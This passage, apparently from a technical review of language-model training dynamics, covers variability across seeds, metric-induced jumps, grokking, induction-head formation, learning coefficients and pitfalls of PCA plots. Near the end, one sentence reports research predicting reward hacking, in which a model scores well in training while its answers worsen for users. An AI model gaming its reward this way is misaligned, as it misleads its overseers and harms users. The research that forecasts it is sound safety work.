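If the error rises along this line, the copies lie in different regions with a barrier between them. Frankle and colleagues treated the copies as in the same region if the highest error on the line was less than 2 percentage points above the average error at the two ends.

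When larger networks were forked at step 0, the error along the path between the two copies' weights rose to the level of guessing. This barrier disappeared when ResNet-20 was forked after 3 per cent of its training on a small image dataset, and when ResNet-50 was forked after 20 per cent of its training on ImageNet.

Copies forked later also have less time to separate, which could explain the result. Frankle and colleagues tested this by restarting the learning-rate schedule after the fork and training every copy for the full length. This made no difference for the two networks they tested this way.

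Two copies with no barrier between them can still give different answers. The missing barrier shows only that the error stays low along the line between them, and Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that models with almost the same loss can disagree about many predictions.

Truong used forks to ask how much of a network's later behaviour depends on its checkpoint and how much on the randomness that follows. He trained one-layer transformers to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. The main experiment used ten seeds and 114 checkpoints. From each checkpoint, he ran three pairs of continuations. Both members of a pair received the same batches, but one had three times the usual weight decay for the first 200 steps. The response is the difference in the logarithm of their test loss. He then calculated

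ρ = σ²_checkpoint / (σ²_checkpoint + σ²_continuation)

The first variance measures how much the response differs between checkpoints, after removing stable differences between runs. The second measures how much it differs between continuations of the same checkpoint. A ρ of 1 would mean the checkpoint completely determines the response.

| Steps after the fork | ρ |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.934 |
| 1,000 | 0.594 |
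| 2,000 | 0.531 |

Over time, the differences between continuations grew much faster than the differences between checkpoints. After 500 steps, one pair of continuations gave a good estimate of how a checkpoint responds. After 2,000 steps, researchers would need to average about 13 independent pairs for an equally reliable estimate. These figures apply to one small network, one task and one kind of disturbance.

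Truong also found that a measurement can work within a run but fail between runs. He described each checkpoint by 15 statistics of its weights, activations and gradients. Within a run, these helped predict how a checkpoint would respond, even after he accounted for its losses and the size of its weights. He then used them to find checkpoints from different runs that should respond alike. The matches seemed 16 per cent better than those based on losses and weight size alone, but in 30 per cent of trials, a control with shuffled statistics did at least as well. Two checkpoints from different seeds can therefore have similar statistics and still be at different points in their development.

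### The same role in a different place

Rivière and Trott studied how Pythia models use context to interpret ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", for example, "marinated" shows that "lamb" means meat. They looked for attention heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that clarifies its meaning. In all nine new runs of the 14-million-parameter model, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

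Averaging each layer across seeds would hide this. If the head has an attention weight of 0.7 wherever it forms and other heads have 0.1, both layers would average about 0.4, as if every model had two weak heads. The head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because heads in a layer work in parallel and the model adds up their outputs, so swapping two heads doesn't change the model's output. Researchers therefore have to identify the head in each run by what it does.

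The contrast between regular timing and irregular location is less certain than it looks. Rivière and Trott know the layer exactly, but Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so they could miss differences of hundreds of steps in onset between seeds.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found a similar contrast for heads that attend to the previous token, which he measured in nine seeds at each of four model sizes. This attention typically emerged between steps 512 and 2,000, while the position of the heads varied more. Larger models developed it earlier and more strongly.

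Trott lists five ways a finding might carry over from one model to another: what a component does, when it forms, where it is, how it works with other components, and which region of weight or activation space it occupies. A study can support one of these without supporting the others. Induction heads, for example, do the same job in many models and depend on an earlier head, but nobody can predict which head in a layer will become one.

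The location of a component can be partly consistent across seeds. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces "transport heads", which pass on grammatical information, in ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. At the end of training, the most important head was in the last third of the layers in every run, at an average depth of 83 per cent. In Pythia 1B, the most important head was at 81 per cent. But the three most important heads changed during every run, and in six runs the top head changed too. A researcher who identified the top head in one final model and then looked at the same position in other runs, or earlier in the same run, would often be measuring the wrong head.

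### When developers train a large model only once

Few organisations can afford to train a large model several times for research. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each with a different seed, but the intermediate checkpoints are not public.

A single training run can support claims about the network it produced. For example, researchers can report that a structure was missing at one checkpoint and present at the next, or that removing it damages a particular ability. But one run isn't enough to conclude that the same procedure would usually produce the structure, or produce it at about the same step.

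Training smaller models with several seeds can give a rough idea of how much a large model's results are likely to vary. If onsets in small models differ by 10 per cent between seeds, a 5 per cent difference between two large models is no evidence that their recipes matter, but a tenfold difference probably has a cause other than the seed. However, PolyPythias shows that the variation can increase with size, and a large run may be an outlier of a type that never appeared in the small ones. Forking the large run takes less compute than repeating it, but shows only the effect of randomness after the fork.

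Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the purpose of the study. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who average over seeds have already decided that the details of each run are noise. That makes sense if they want to explain what a training procedure generally produces. But a company that has deployed one model needs to know those details too.

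## Does a sudden jump in a curve mean a sudden change in the model?

Plotting each run separately reveals jumps that averaging over seeds can hide, but a jump in a single run doesn't necessarily mean the model changed suddenly inside. Gradual change can show up as a jump because of the scoring rule, or because the parts of a mechanism are of little use until all of them work. The opposite also happens, when many small jumps add up to a smooth loss curve.

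### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, examined "emergent abilities", skills that small language models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. They compared finished models of different sizes, but their reasoning applies equally to checkpoints. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p. If the errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer:

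| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.107 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.349 |

The first two columns change by the same amount in every row, but about 70 per cent of the gain in the last column comes in the final step. Errors in real answers aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula is only an approximation.

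A small test makes the jump look more sudden. On a test of 100 questions with ten-token answers, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.6 has a 55 per cent chance of getting no answer completely right. It would then score zero, as if it had no ability at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. When they generated more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option has the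 highest probability and 0 otherwise.

The same thing happens during training. In the small transformers studied in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, the log-probability of the correct answer got halfway to its final value 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50 per cent.

Exact match is still a reasonable measure, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. A model's ability to give completely correct answers may really develop late and quickly. But the jump in that score isn't evidence that the mechanism producing the answers changed suddenly.

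### Jumps that survive a change of metric

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using two continuous metrics. These were the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. On both metrics, as with accuracy, performance began to improve markedly only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. This is evidence that the jump is not purely an artefact of the metric. However, late in training the loss can take many thousands of steps to fall slightly, so an improvement that looks sudden when plotted against loss may be gradual when plotted against training steps.

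Other replies are harder to assess. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script, don't fit the claim that predictability depends on the metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length, vocabulary and KL divergence. A single scoring rule can't explain all of these jumps, but word length and vocabulary are closely related, and a change in the training schedule could shift every measure at once.

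Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms. A continuous metric can't settle this, because even a jump that still appears with one may come from a mechanism that formed gradually. Grokking is the best-studied example.

### Grokking and a mechanism that forms out of sight

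In grokking, a network learns its training examples early but starts to answer new ones correctly only after a long delay. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside one such network during the delay.

Researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and every epoch used all of it. Accuracy on these pairs soon reached 100 per cent. Accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low for thousands of epochs, then rose to nearly 100 per cent after about epoch 10,000.

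The finished network adds by rotating around a circle, so that a sum above 112 wraps round to the correct remainder:

1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called a frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two numbers with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
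3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency can't clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. This network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When Nanda and colleagues removed all other frequencies from its logits, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they removed the key frequencies instead, performance fell to chance.

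They turned these two tests into progress measures that they could compute at every checkpoint. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept, so it falls as the circular mechanism becomes able to do the task alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to rely on the mechanism for pairs it had memorised.

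| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The mechanism therefore formed over about 8,000 epochs while the ordinary training and test losses were flat. Performance on new pairs jumped only when the network lost its memorised solution. Weight decay drives this change, because the circular mechanism solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. The networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes three stages in two-layer networks, with weight decay pruning the frequencies that the final solution doesn't use.

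The mechanism formed gradually, but the network changed much faster during clean-up, when training removed the competing mechanism. The sum of the squared weights dropped sharply, and the embedding quickly became concentrated in a few frequencies.

### A measure built from the finished network

Nanda and colleagues could compute restricted and excluded loss only because they had already taken the finished network apart. The key frequencies also differ from seed to seed:

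| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

The main run and seed 1 have no frequency in common, so restricted loss computed with the main run's frequencies would miss the mechanism in seed 1. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that avoids this problem by removing each of the 56 distinct frequencies in turn and taking the highest resulting loss. They report broadly similar curves. A researcher could use this version during a run, but would have to know in advance that the network would learn this kind of mechanism.

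Measures defined using the final model can also mislead. The distance between a checkpoint's weights and the final weights always reaches zero by the end of training, and it may shrink smoothly whether or not any mechanism is forming. Excluded loss is better evidence because it shows that the network's answers at that checkpoint already depend on the key frequencies.

Even with these measures, Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. All five runs had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Barez and colleagues add that no study has shown that the numerical findings about grokking apply to language models, which train on far more data, with different weight decay and far fewer passes over the same text.

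### When every part needs the others

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for gradual change behind a different jump, the formation of induction heads. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on an artificial task. Each sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, for which the network had to give the matching label. Labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help.

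The networks first learned that the answer must be one of the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50 per cent accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose quickly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

A toy model shows how parts that would each learn smoothly can produce this curve together. Singh and colleagues used three vectors, but three numbers a, b and c are enough. Training adjusts them so that their product reaches 1:

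L = ½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc). If a, b and c all start at 0.1, that rate is only about 0.01. If b and c were already 1, with a still at 0.1, it would be 0.9. When all three grow together, the product abc takes about 8 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, and only about 1.4 more to reach 0.73. With b and c held at 1, a rises fastest at the start and then levels off, with no initial plateau.

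Singh and colleagues did the equivalent in a transformer by "clamping" activations. From the first step of training, they supplied the correct result of some operations and let the network learn the rest. Researchers usually intervene on saved checkpoints, which can show what a part does but not how it affects the learning of other parts. These were the results for a network with one second-layer head:

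| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar |
| All first-layer operations | Matching and copying the label | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
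| First layer and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying the label | Smooth decline |

They conclude that the jump comes mainly from three interacting parts: the first layer copies each token into the next position, the model matches queries to keys, and it copies the label to the output. Researchers had often assumed that the last part was easy to learn.

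The division also helps explain when the jump comes. Matching took longer to learn when the data had more kinds of character, but copying was slowed only by adding more labels, which did not affect matching. Both changes delayed the jump in the full network, and its loss curve alone could not show that the causes differed.

The full network had eight heads in its second layer, and many became induction heads whose contributions added up. Accuracy was about 98 per cent both with the strongest head removed and with only that head left. Removing any other single head made almost no difference, so removing heads one at a time would miss most of the induction heads, as it can with neurons. Networks that Singh and colleagues trained with just one second-layer head still learned the task, but later.

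Barez and colleagues attribute the sharp transition to the combined effect of many heads that develop gradually. That doesn't explain why the loss also jumped in networks with only one second-layer head. Interaction between the parts of a single circuit explains more of these results.

The study is small, and clamping supplies perfected operations, which no network has early in training. The experiments show that these parts can produce a jump by slowing one another's development. It is unknown whether the same three parts set the timing in a large language model, which also has MLP layers and trains on ordinary text.

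### Jumps hidden in a smooth loss curve

Averaging over examples can hide jumps in what a model learns, just as averaging over seeds can hide jumps in individual runs. Chang and colleagues (2024), as described by Barez and colleagues, tracked the loss on a million individual tokens in five pretraining runs. The loss on single tokens rose and fell suddenly, at consistent points across runs.

One token may need several skills, though, and its loss combines them. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate them with a method called POLCA. It divides the change in each example's loss among different directions in which the weights moved:

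1. At each checkpoint, find the directions in weight space in which the loss curves most steeply, leaving out directions already on the list. Then discard those along which the average loss rose over the whole run.
2. For each example x and direction b, estimate how much the movement along b changed the loss on x. The main term is ⟨b, ∇L(x)⟩ · ⟨b, w(t+1) − w(t)⟩, where ⟨ , ⟩ is a dot product, and a further term corrects for curvature.
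3. Add up these changes over training, and group examples whose curves along the same direction are similar.

Suppose an example's gradient is −2 along one direction and 1 along another, and the weights move by 0.1 along the first and 0.05 along the second. The first movement changes the loss by −0.2 and the second by 0.05. The ordinary loss curve shows only their sum, −0.15.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tried POLCA on a model that adds three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, the groups corresponded to the digit's position in the answer. With POLCA, they also found the skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary curves had not separated. They also report interpretable groups in a model of English.

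Their definition of a hidden breakthrough is weaker than the name suggests. They find the step where a curve's slope increases most, as Chen and colleagues did for BERT, and call the breakthrough hidden if, on average over the group, that step falls where the overall loss is already flat. Every curve has such a step, so the definition tests when a change begins but not whether it is abrupt. A researcher would also need to measure how long the change takes and compare it with randomly chosen groups of examples. The results also depend on the chosen directions, and the estimates become less reliable when the weights move far between checkpoints.

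### Stages in the shape of the loss

Another way to look for hidden transitions is to ask how tightly the loss constrains the weights at each checkpoint. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this. Take all the weight settings near a checkpoint whose loss is within a small amount ε of the checkpoint's own. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

For a single weight w with the minimum at zero, λ depends on how flat the minimum is:

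| Loss near the minimum | Width of the region | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| The same for all w | Does not shrink | 0 |

When the loss is a sum of such terms, their coefficients add up, so a model with a million weights that each contributed a w² term would have a λ of 500,000. Real networks have many combinations of weights that hardly affect the loss, which makes λ smaller. A low λ therefore indicates a simpler solution, one that needs less precision in its weights.

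Researchers can't compute the volume directly for a large network, so they estimate it by taking many small random steps around the checkpoint, with a pull back towards it, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The estimate can depend on the step size and the strength of the pull. The definition also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, which is doubtful for a checkpoint in the middle of training.

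In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ through the training of a small language model. According to Barez and colleagues, the estimated coefficient changes course when recognisable events occur, including stages in the formation of internal structure. This suggests that training has stages that aren't visible in the loss curve alone, and that researchers can use λ to detect them without defining a particular structure. A later refinement estimates λ for one attention head at a time. In a two-layer model, heads with the same function had similar curves, and researchers comparing the curves found a previously unknown group of heads that memorise common token sequences.

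Researchers found these matches between λ and other events by looking back over finished runs. Barez and colleagues report that no one has yet used λ to predict a transition before it happened. Estimating λ for single heads takes a lot of compute, and researchers have done it only in toy models. *The Geometric Anatomy* measured λ in its smallest transformer and found no distinct change before abilities appeared. It mostly describes λ as peaking around step 400 and then declining, but in one caption λ rises with accuracy on modular arithmetic, so the basic pattern is unclear.

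### Which change came first?

Claims that one change precedes another depend on how researchers date both. Suppose that a structure's score rises steadily from 0 at step 1,000 to 1 at step 5,000, and an ability's score rises from 0 to 1 between steps 2,500 and 3,000:

| Criterion for both | Onset of structure | Onset of ability | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,000 | 2,625 | Structure |
| 0.75 | 4,000 | 2,875 | Ability |

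*The Geometric Anatomy* contains a real case. It proposes a precursor called RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations really uses. If σ̄ᵢ are the singular values of the activation matrix, scaled to sum to 1, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ σ̄ᵢ log σ̄ᵢ)

RankMe is 2 for two equal singular values and about 1.4 for values of 0.9 and 0.1. The study trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks with three levels of difficulty. RankMe fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and then recovered. It counts as a precursor if its lowest point comes before the model acquires the task. A model has acquired a task when its accuracy reaches at least 50 per cent and stays there for three checkpoints.

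For the hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), the study reports a precursor in every case. But this changes if log-probability defines acquisition instead. The columns give the share of the way from the initial to the final log-probability that a model must cover:

| Parameters | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | Accuracy of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405,000 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
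| 1.8 million | 0% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4 million | 0% | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25.2 million | 0% | 33% | 89% | 100% | 89% |
| 85 million | 0% | 22% | 78% | 100% | 89% |

RankMe precedes every hard task or none of them, depending on the criterion. The paper defends the accuracy criterion because models answer at most 15 per cent of questions correctly at the two lower log-probability thresholds, so they can't yet do the task. That is a good reason to use accuracy to judge when an ability becomes usable. The lower thresholds are more relevant to when learning starts, and at the 25 per cent threshold the answers had begun to improve before RankMe reached its lowest point.

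The last column also does not match the headline figure of 100 per cent. This may be because the headline table covers only the middle difficulty level, while 89 per cent corresponds to eight of nine combinations of task and level.

The other checks give some support to the main result. It held for accuracy thresholds from 30 to 70 per cent, and when models had to stay above the threshold for 5 or 10 checkpoints. With three seeds, it also held in all 54 combinations of task, size and seed, although the acquisition step typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds.

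None of these checks addresses the simpler explanation that RankMe's lowest point precedes the hard tasks only because it comes early for every task. The models acquired the hard tasks at the middle level only after about step 2,600, so any event in the first 1,000 steps would pass the same test. The learning-rate warm-up, for example, ended at step 1,000 in all these runs, so it also preceded every one of those tasks. A useful precursor would come earlier when the ability comes earlier, and the paper concedes that RankMe doesn't predict the order within the group of hard tasks. Nor does the collapse guarantee that a model will learn the task, since it also occurred for multiplication in the smallest model, which never learned to multiply two-digit numbers.

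The study froze one layer of the smallest model during the collapse, an intervention that could have provided better evidence, but the effects varied with the seed. Freezing the input layer made the model learn three-digit addition 8,000 steps sooner in one run and later in another. The paper acknowledges that this experiment gives no reliable causal evidence.

The length of a reported lead also depends on the criterion. For a logical deduction task in Pythia 2.8B, the paper reports a lead of about 49,000 steps. This appears to run from step 1,000, by which point RankMe had recovered, to step 50,000, when accuracy was 24 per cent. Under the 50 per cent criterion used for the small models, the lead would be about 142,000 steps.

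### Predictions made in advance

A researcher who already knows when an ability appeared can search earlier checkpoints for anything that changed first, and may find something that did so by chance. Suppose ten unrelated measures each have a 50 per cent chance of changing before the ability appears in any given run. The chance that at least one of them changes first in all five runs is 1 − (1 − 1/32)¹⁰, or about 27 per cent. Looking only at runs in which the ability appeared also hides false alarms, where the measure changed but the ability never appeared.

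To show that a measure can predict a change in a model, researchers would need to fix the measure, the threshold and the expected delay in advance, apply them to new runs, and count both misses and false alarms. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence for early warning from a model's internals falls short of this, because researchers analysed the finished mechanism first and then applied their measure to checkpoints saved earlier in training. They cite the attention patterns that precede grammatical ability in BERT, and circuits for recalling facts that form before factual knowledge improves, as signs that internal changes can appear early enough to be useful. They still want tests on new runs before anyone relies on such signals.

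The survey describes more progress with forecasts based on behaviour. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task, which makes an ability appear in less capable models than usual. By measuring how this shift grows with the amount of fine-tuning data, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Another group used signs such as reward-model uncertainty and output diversity to predict reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores during training while its answers get worse for users. Their predictor had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, so it ranks a case that leads to reward hacking above one that doesn't 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

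Understanding a mechanism can also help researchers predict new behaviour. Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits that differ in how efficiently they use weights. According to Barez and colleagues, this explanation predicted two new effects, which experiments then confirmed. In one of them, "ungrokking", a network that has already generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on a much smaller dataset.

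## When does a picture of training mislead?

Many studies draw training as a path on a plot, with one point for each checkpoint and a line joining the points in order. The path may bend, loop back or separate from another model's path. Some of these shapes come from how the researchers made the plot, but readers can easily mistake them for events in training. For example, a process that learns nothing can still produce a smooth curve with a clear turning point.

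### From checkpoints to points on a page

Researchers first describe each checkpoint by one long vector, which can contain the model's weights, its activations on the probe set, or its outputs, such as the loss on each of 10,000 tokens. They then reduce each vector to two numbers, most often by principal component analysis (PCA).

PCA finds the directions in which the points are most spread out. If x_t is the vector for checkpoint t and x̄ is the average over all n checkpoints, the first principal component is the vector v of length 1 that maximises the variance

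(1/n) · Σ [v · (x_t − x̄)]², summed over all checkpoints t

Each later component maximises the same quantity among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. A checkpoint's coordinates in the plot are the dot products of x_t − x̄ with the first two components. If these two components account for 80 per cent of the total variance, the plot omits the remaining 20 per cent.

The meaning of distance in a plot depends on which vector represents each network. Weights are a risky choice because two networks can have different weights and identical outputs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* that, in a network with ReLU units, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged. They trained an image classifier with batches of 128 and of 8,192 images and plotted the loss along the straight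 line between the two solutions. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch one in a narrow valley. Adding weight decay reversed the widths, although the small-batch network did better on new images in both cases. The widths mainly reflected the size of the weights, because a change of fixed size raises the loss more when the weights are small. When Li and colleagues scaled the change to the size of each unit's weights, the valleys differed much less in width, and the wider ones belonged to the networks that generalised better.

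The largest movements in weight space may also have little effect on the outputs. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) uses a method closely related to PCA to divide the changes between 51 checkpoints of Pythia 70M into 50 "modes", directions along which many weights move in fixed proportion. The five modes with the most movement reproduced little of the change in the model's logits (an R² of 0.13, where 1 is perfect), while the five with the largest effect on the logits reproduced much more (0.73). A plot of the leading directions in weight space can therefore miss much of the change in behaviour.

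### A random walk also draws a smooth curve

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a path with no goal. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step:

x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t

The steps ξ average zero and are independent of one another. For a long walk with far more dimensions than steps, they proved that component k has this share of the variance:

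ρ_k = 6 / (π²k²)

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 60.8% | 15.2% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% |

The first two components of the random walk through 10,000 dimensions together account for 76 per cent of the variance, which the paper rounds up to about 80. The walk therefore appears to take place mostly in two dimensions. Finding that two components capture three quarters of the variance in a training run is thus not, on its own, evidence that training follows a simple course.

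The explanation starts from a property of high-dimensional spaces: two random directions are almost always close to a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two points on a walk with steps of length 1 is then the number of steps between them. In a walk of 100 steps, the distances are:

- from the start to the middle, √50, or about 7.1;
- from the middle to the end, also about 7.1;
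- from the start to the end, √100, or 10.

These three points form a right-angled triangle, so the path bends at the middle even though nothing special happened there. PCA depends only on the distances between points, and here those distances depend only on the number of steps between them, so every such walk gives nearly the same picture.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive the share of variance in each principal component of a random walk from the table of dot products between all pairs of positions. For a long walk, applying the inverse of this table to a sequence u(t) gives roughly 2u(t) − u(t − 1) − u(t + 1). This multiplies the cosine wave cos(πkt/n) by 2(1 − cos(πk/n)), which is about π²k²/n² when k is small. The original table multiplies the wave by the reciprocal, so the variance of the kth component is proportional to 1/k². The shares must add up to 1, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6,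 so the kth share is 6/(π²k²).

The position on component k is thus proportional to (1/k) · cos(πkt/n):

| Share of the walk completed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |
| Second component | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Plotting these two against each other gives a parabola. Other pairs give other Lissajous curves, the figures a point traces when it swings horizontally and vertically at different rates. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

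The parabola comes from a walk whose steps are all of the same kind, and whose start and end are the two points furthest apart. Someone who mistook it for a training run might wrongly see a phase change at the halfway point and a return to the original state in the second half.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then compared the random walk with real training. They recorded the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, at every step of three stretches of 1,500 steps, and projected them at random into 30,000 dimensions to make PCA feasible. In the middle of training, the plotted paths looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The share of variance explained by each component also matched, except that the first component's share was larger than in a random walk, especially at the end of training. A random walk with a steady drift in one direction would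 show the same difference.

A simple linear classifier, by contrast, moved more directly than a random walk at first. Later it resembled a walk that a constant pull keeps near a minimum. The variance of such a walk is spread more evenly over the components. ResNet-50-v2 was learning, since it reached 71.5 per cent accuracy on images it had not trained on, but PCA of its weights doesn't show this.

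### Plotting a matched walk beside the data

Since a random walk has a known shape, researchers can check whether their own path differs from it. They measure the length of each move between neighbouring checkpoints, ℓ_t = ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖, and build an artificial path with moves of the same lengths in random directions:

y_t = y_{t−1} + ℓ_t · u_t

Here u_t is a random unit vector with as many entries as x_t. The artificial path goes through the same PCA, smoothing and plotting program as the real one. Because it uses the measured step lengths, it also has the run's large early moves and its gaps between checkpoints. Several walks are better than one, particularly for vectors with few entries, because their random directions are not all nearly perpendicular and the walks differ from one another. A second group of walks can include the run's average move to allow for a steady drift.

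If random walks bend in the same places as the data, the bend needs no further explanation. A turn that appears only in the data is worth investigating. If the model seems to return to an earlier state, the researcher can use the full vectors to measure its distance from that state. The distance must fall if the return is real, whereas in a random walk it keeps growing.

In their study of induction heads, Olsson and colleagues computed paths of this kind by applying PCA to the losses on the same 10,000 tokens at every checkpoint. The paths of models with more than one layer turned during the transition. The turn alone would be weak evidence, because a random walk with large early steps can also turn early. It is more convincing because the in-context learning score and the prefix-matching scores, which don't depend on PCA, changed in the same window.

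### One set of axes for all frames and variants

If a program fits PCA afresh for each frame of an animation, the axes can change even if the model stays the same. The vectors v and −v describe the same component, so the software may reverse an axis from one frame to the next. Components with nearly equal variance can also change places. If their variances are 3.1 and 3.0 in one frame and 3.0 and 3.1 in the next, the horizontal and vertical axes swap. Honarvar notes that individual directions can be unstable even when the plane they span is stable. The same can happen when a researcher fits separate axes for each variant and puts the plots side by side.

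Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, avoided this by fitting PCA once to all checkpoints of all variants. They trained 24 variants of a small transformer on sequences of up to 16 pairs (x, y), in which y is a weighted sum of the eight entries of x plus noise. The model has to work out the weighting from the earlier pairs. Each weighting is a "task". The training data contained between 1 and 32,768 tasks, depending on the variant, except for one variant that had an unlimited supply. All the variants started from the same parameters.

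A model can solve this problem by memorising its training tasks or by ridge regression, a general method that also works for new tasks. With few tasks, the transformers went straight to memorising, and with 362 or more they stayed close to ridge regression. Between 16 and 128 tasks, they first approached ridge regression and then shifted towards memorising, which is the "transient structure" in the paper's title. As a result, their loss on new tasks fell and later rose again.

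For the plot, Carroll and colleagues ran the same 512 sequences through every checkpoint. All the sequences used one task that was in every variant's training data. Each sequence gave 16 predictions, so each checkpoint was represented by a vector of 8,192 outputs. They also projected the outputs of the two ideal methods onto the same axes as landmarks, but did not use them to fit those axes. For the intermediate variants, the paths curved towards the ridge landmark before heading for the memorising one.

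Carroll and colleagues note that a random walk would produce a curve of the same shape. They trust the turning points only because these coincide with the lowest loss on new tasks. The landmarks can also mislead. The first two components account for only 27.5 per cent of the variance, so a path can pass close to a landmark in the plot while staying far from it in the other dimensions. The study therefore also reports the full distances to both ideal methods. All the turns come during the learning-rate warm-up, but at different steps, from about 2,600 with 16 tasks to 14,700 with 128, so the shared schedule can't explain the differences.

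When variants share axes, one that moves a long way or has more checkpoints than the others will largely determine those axes, and small changes in the other variants may be invisible. Reporting how much of each variant's variance the two axes retain makes this easy to spot. Shared axes also make little sense for the weights of runs with different seeds, because a different head or neuron may do the same job in each run, but outputs on a common probe set don't have this problem.

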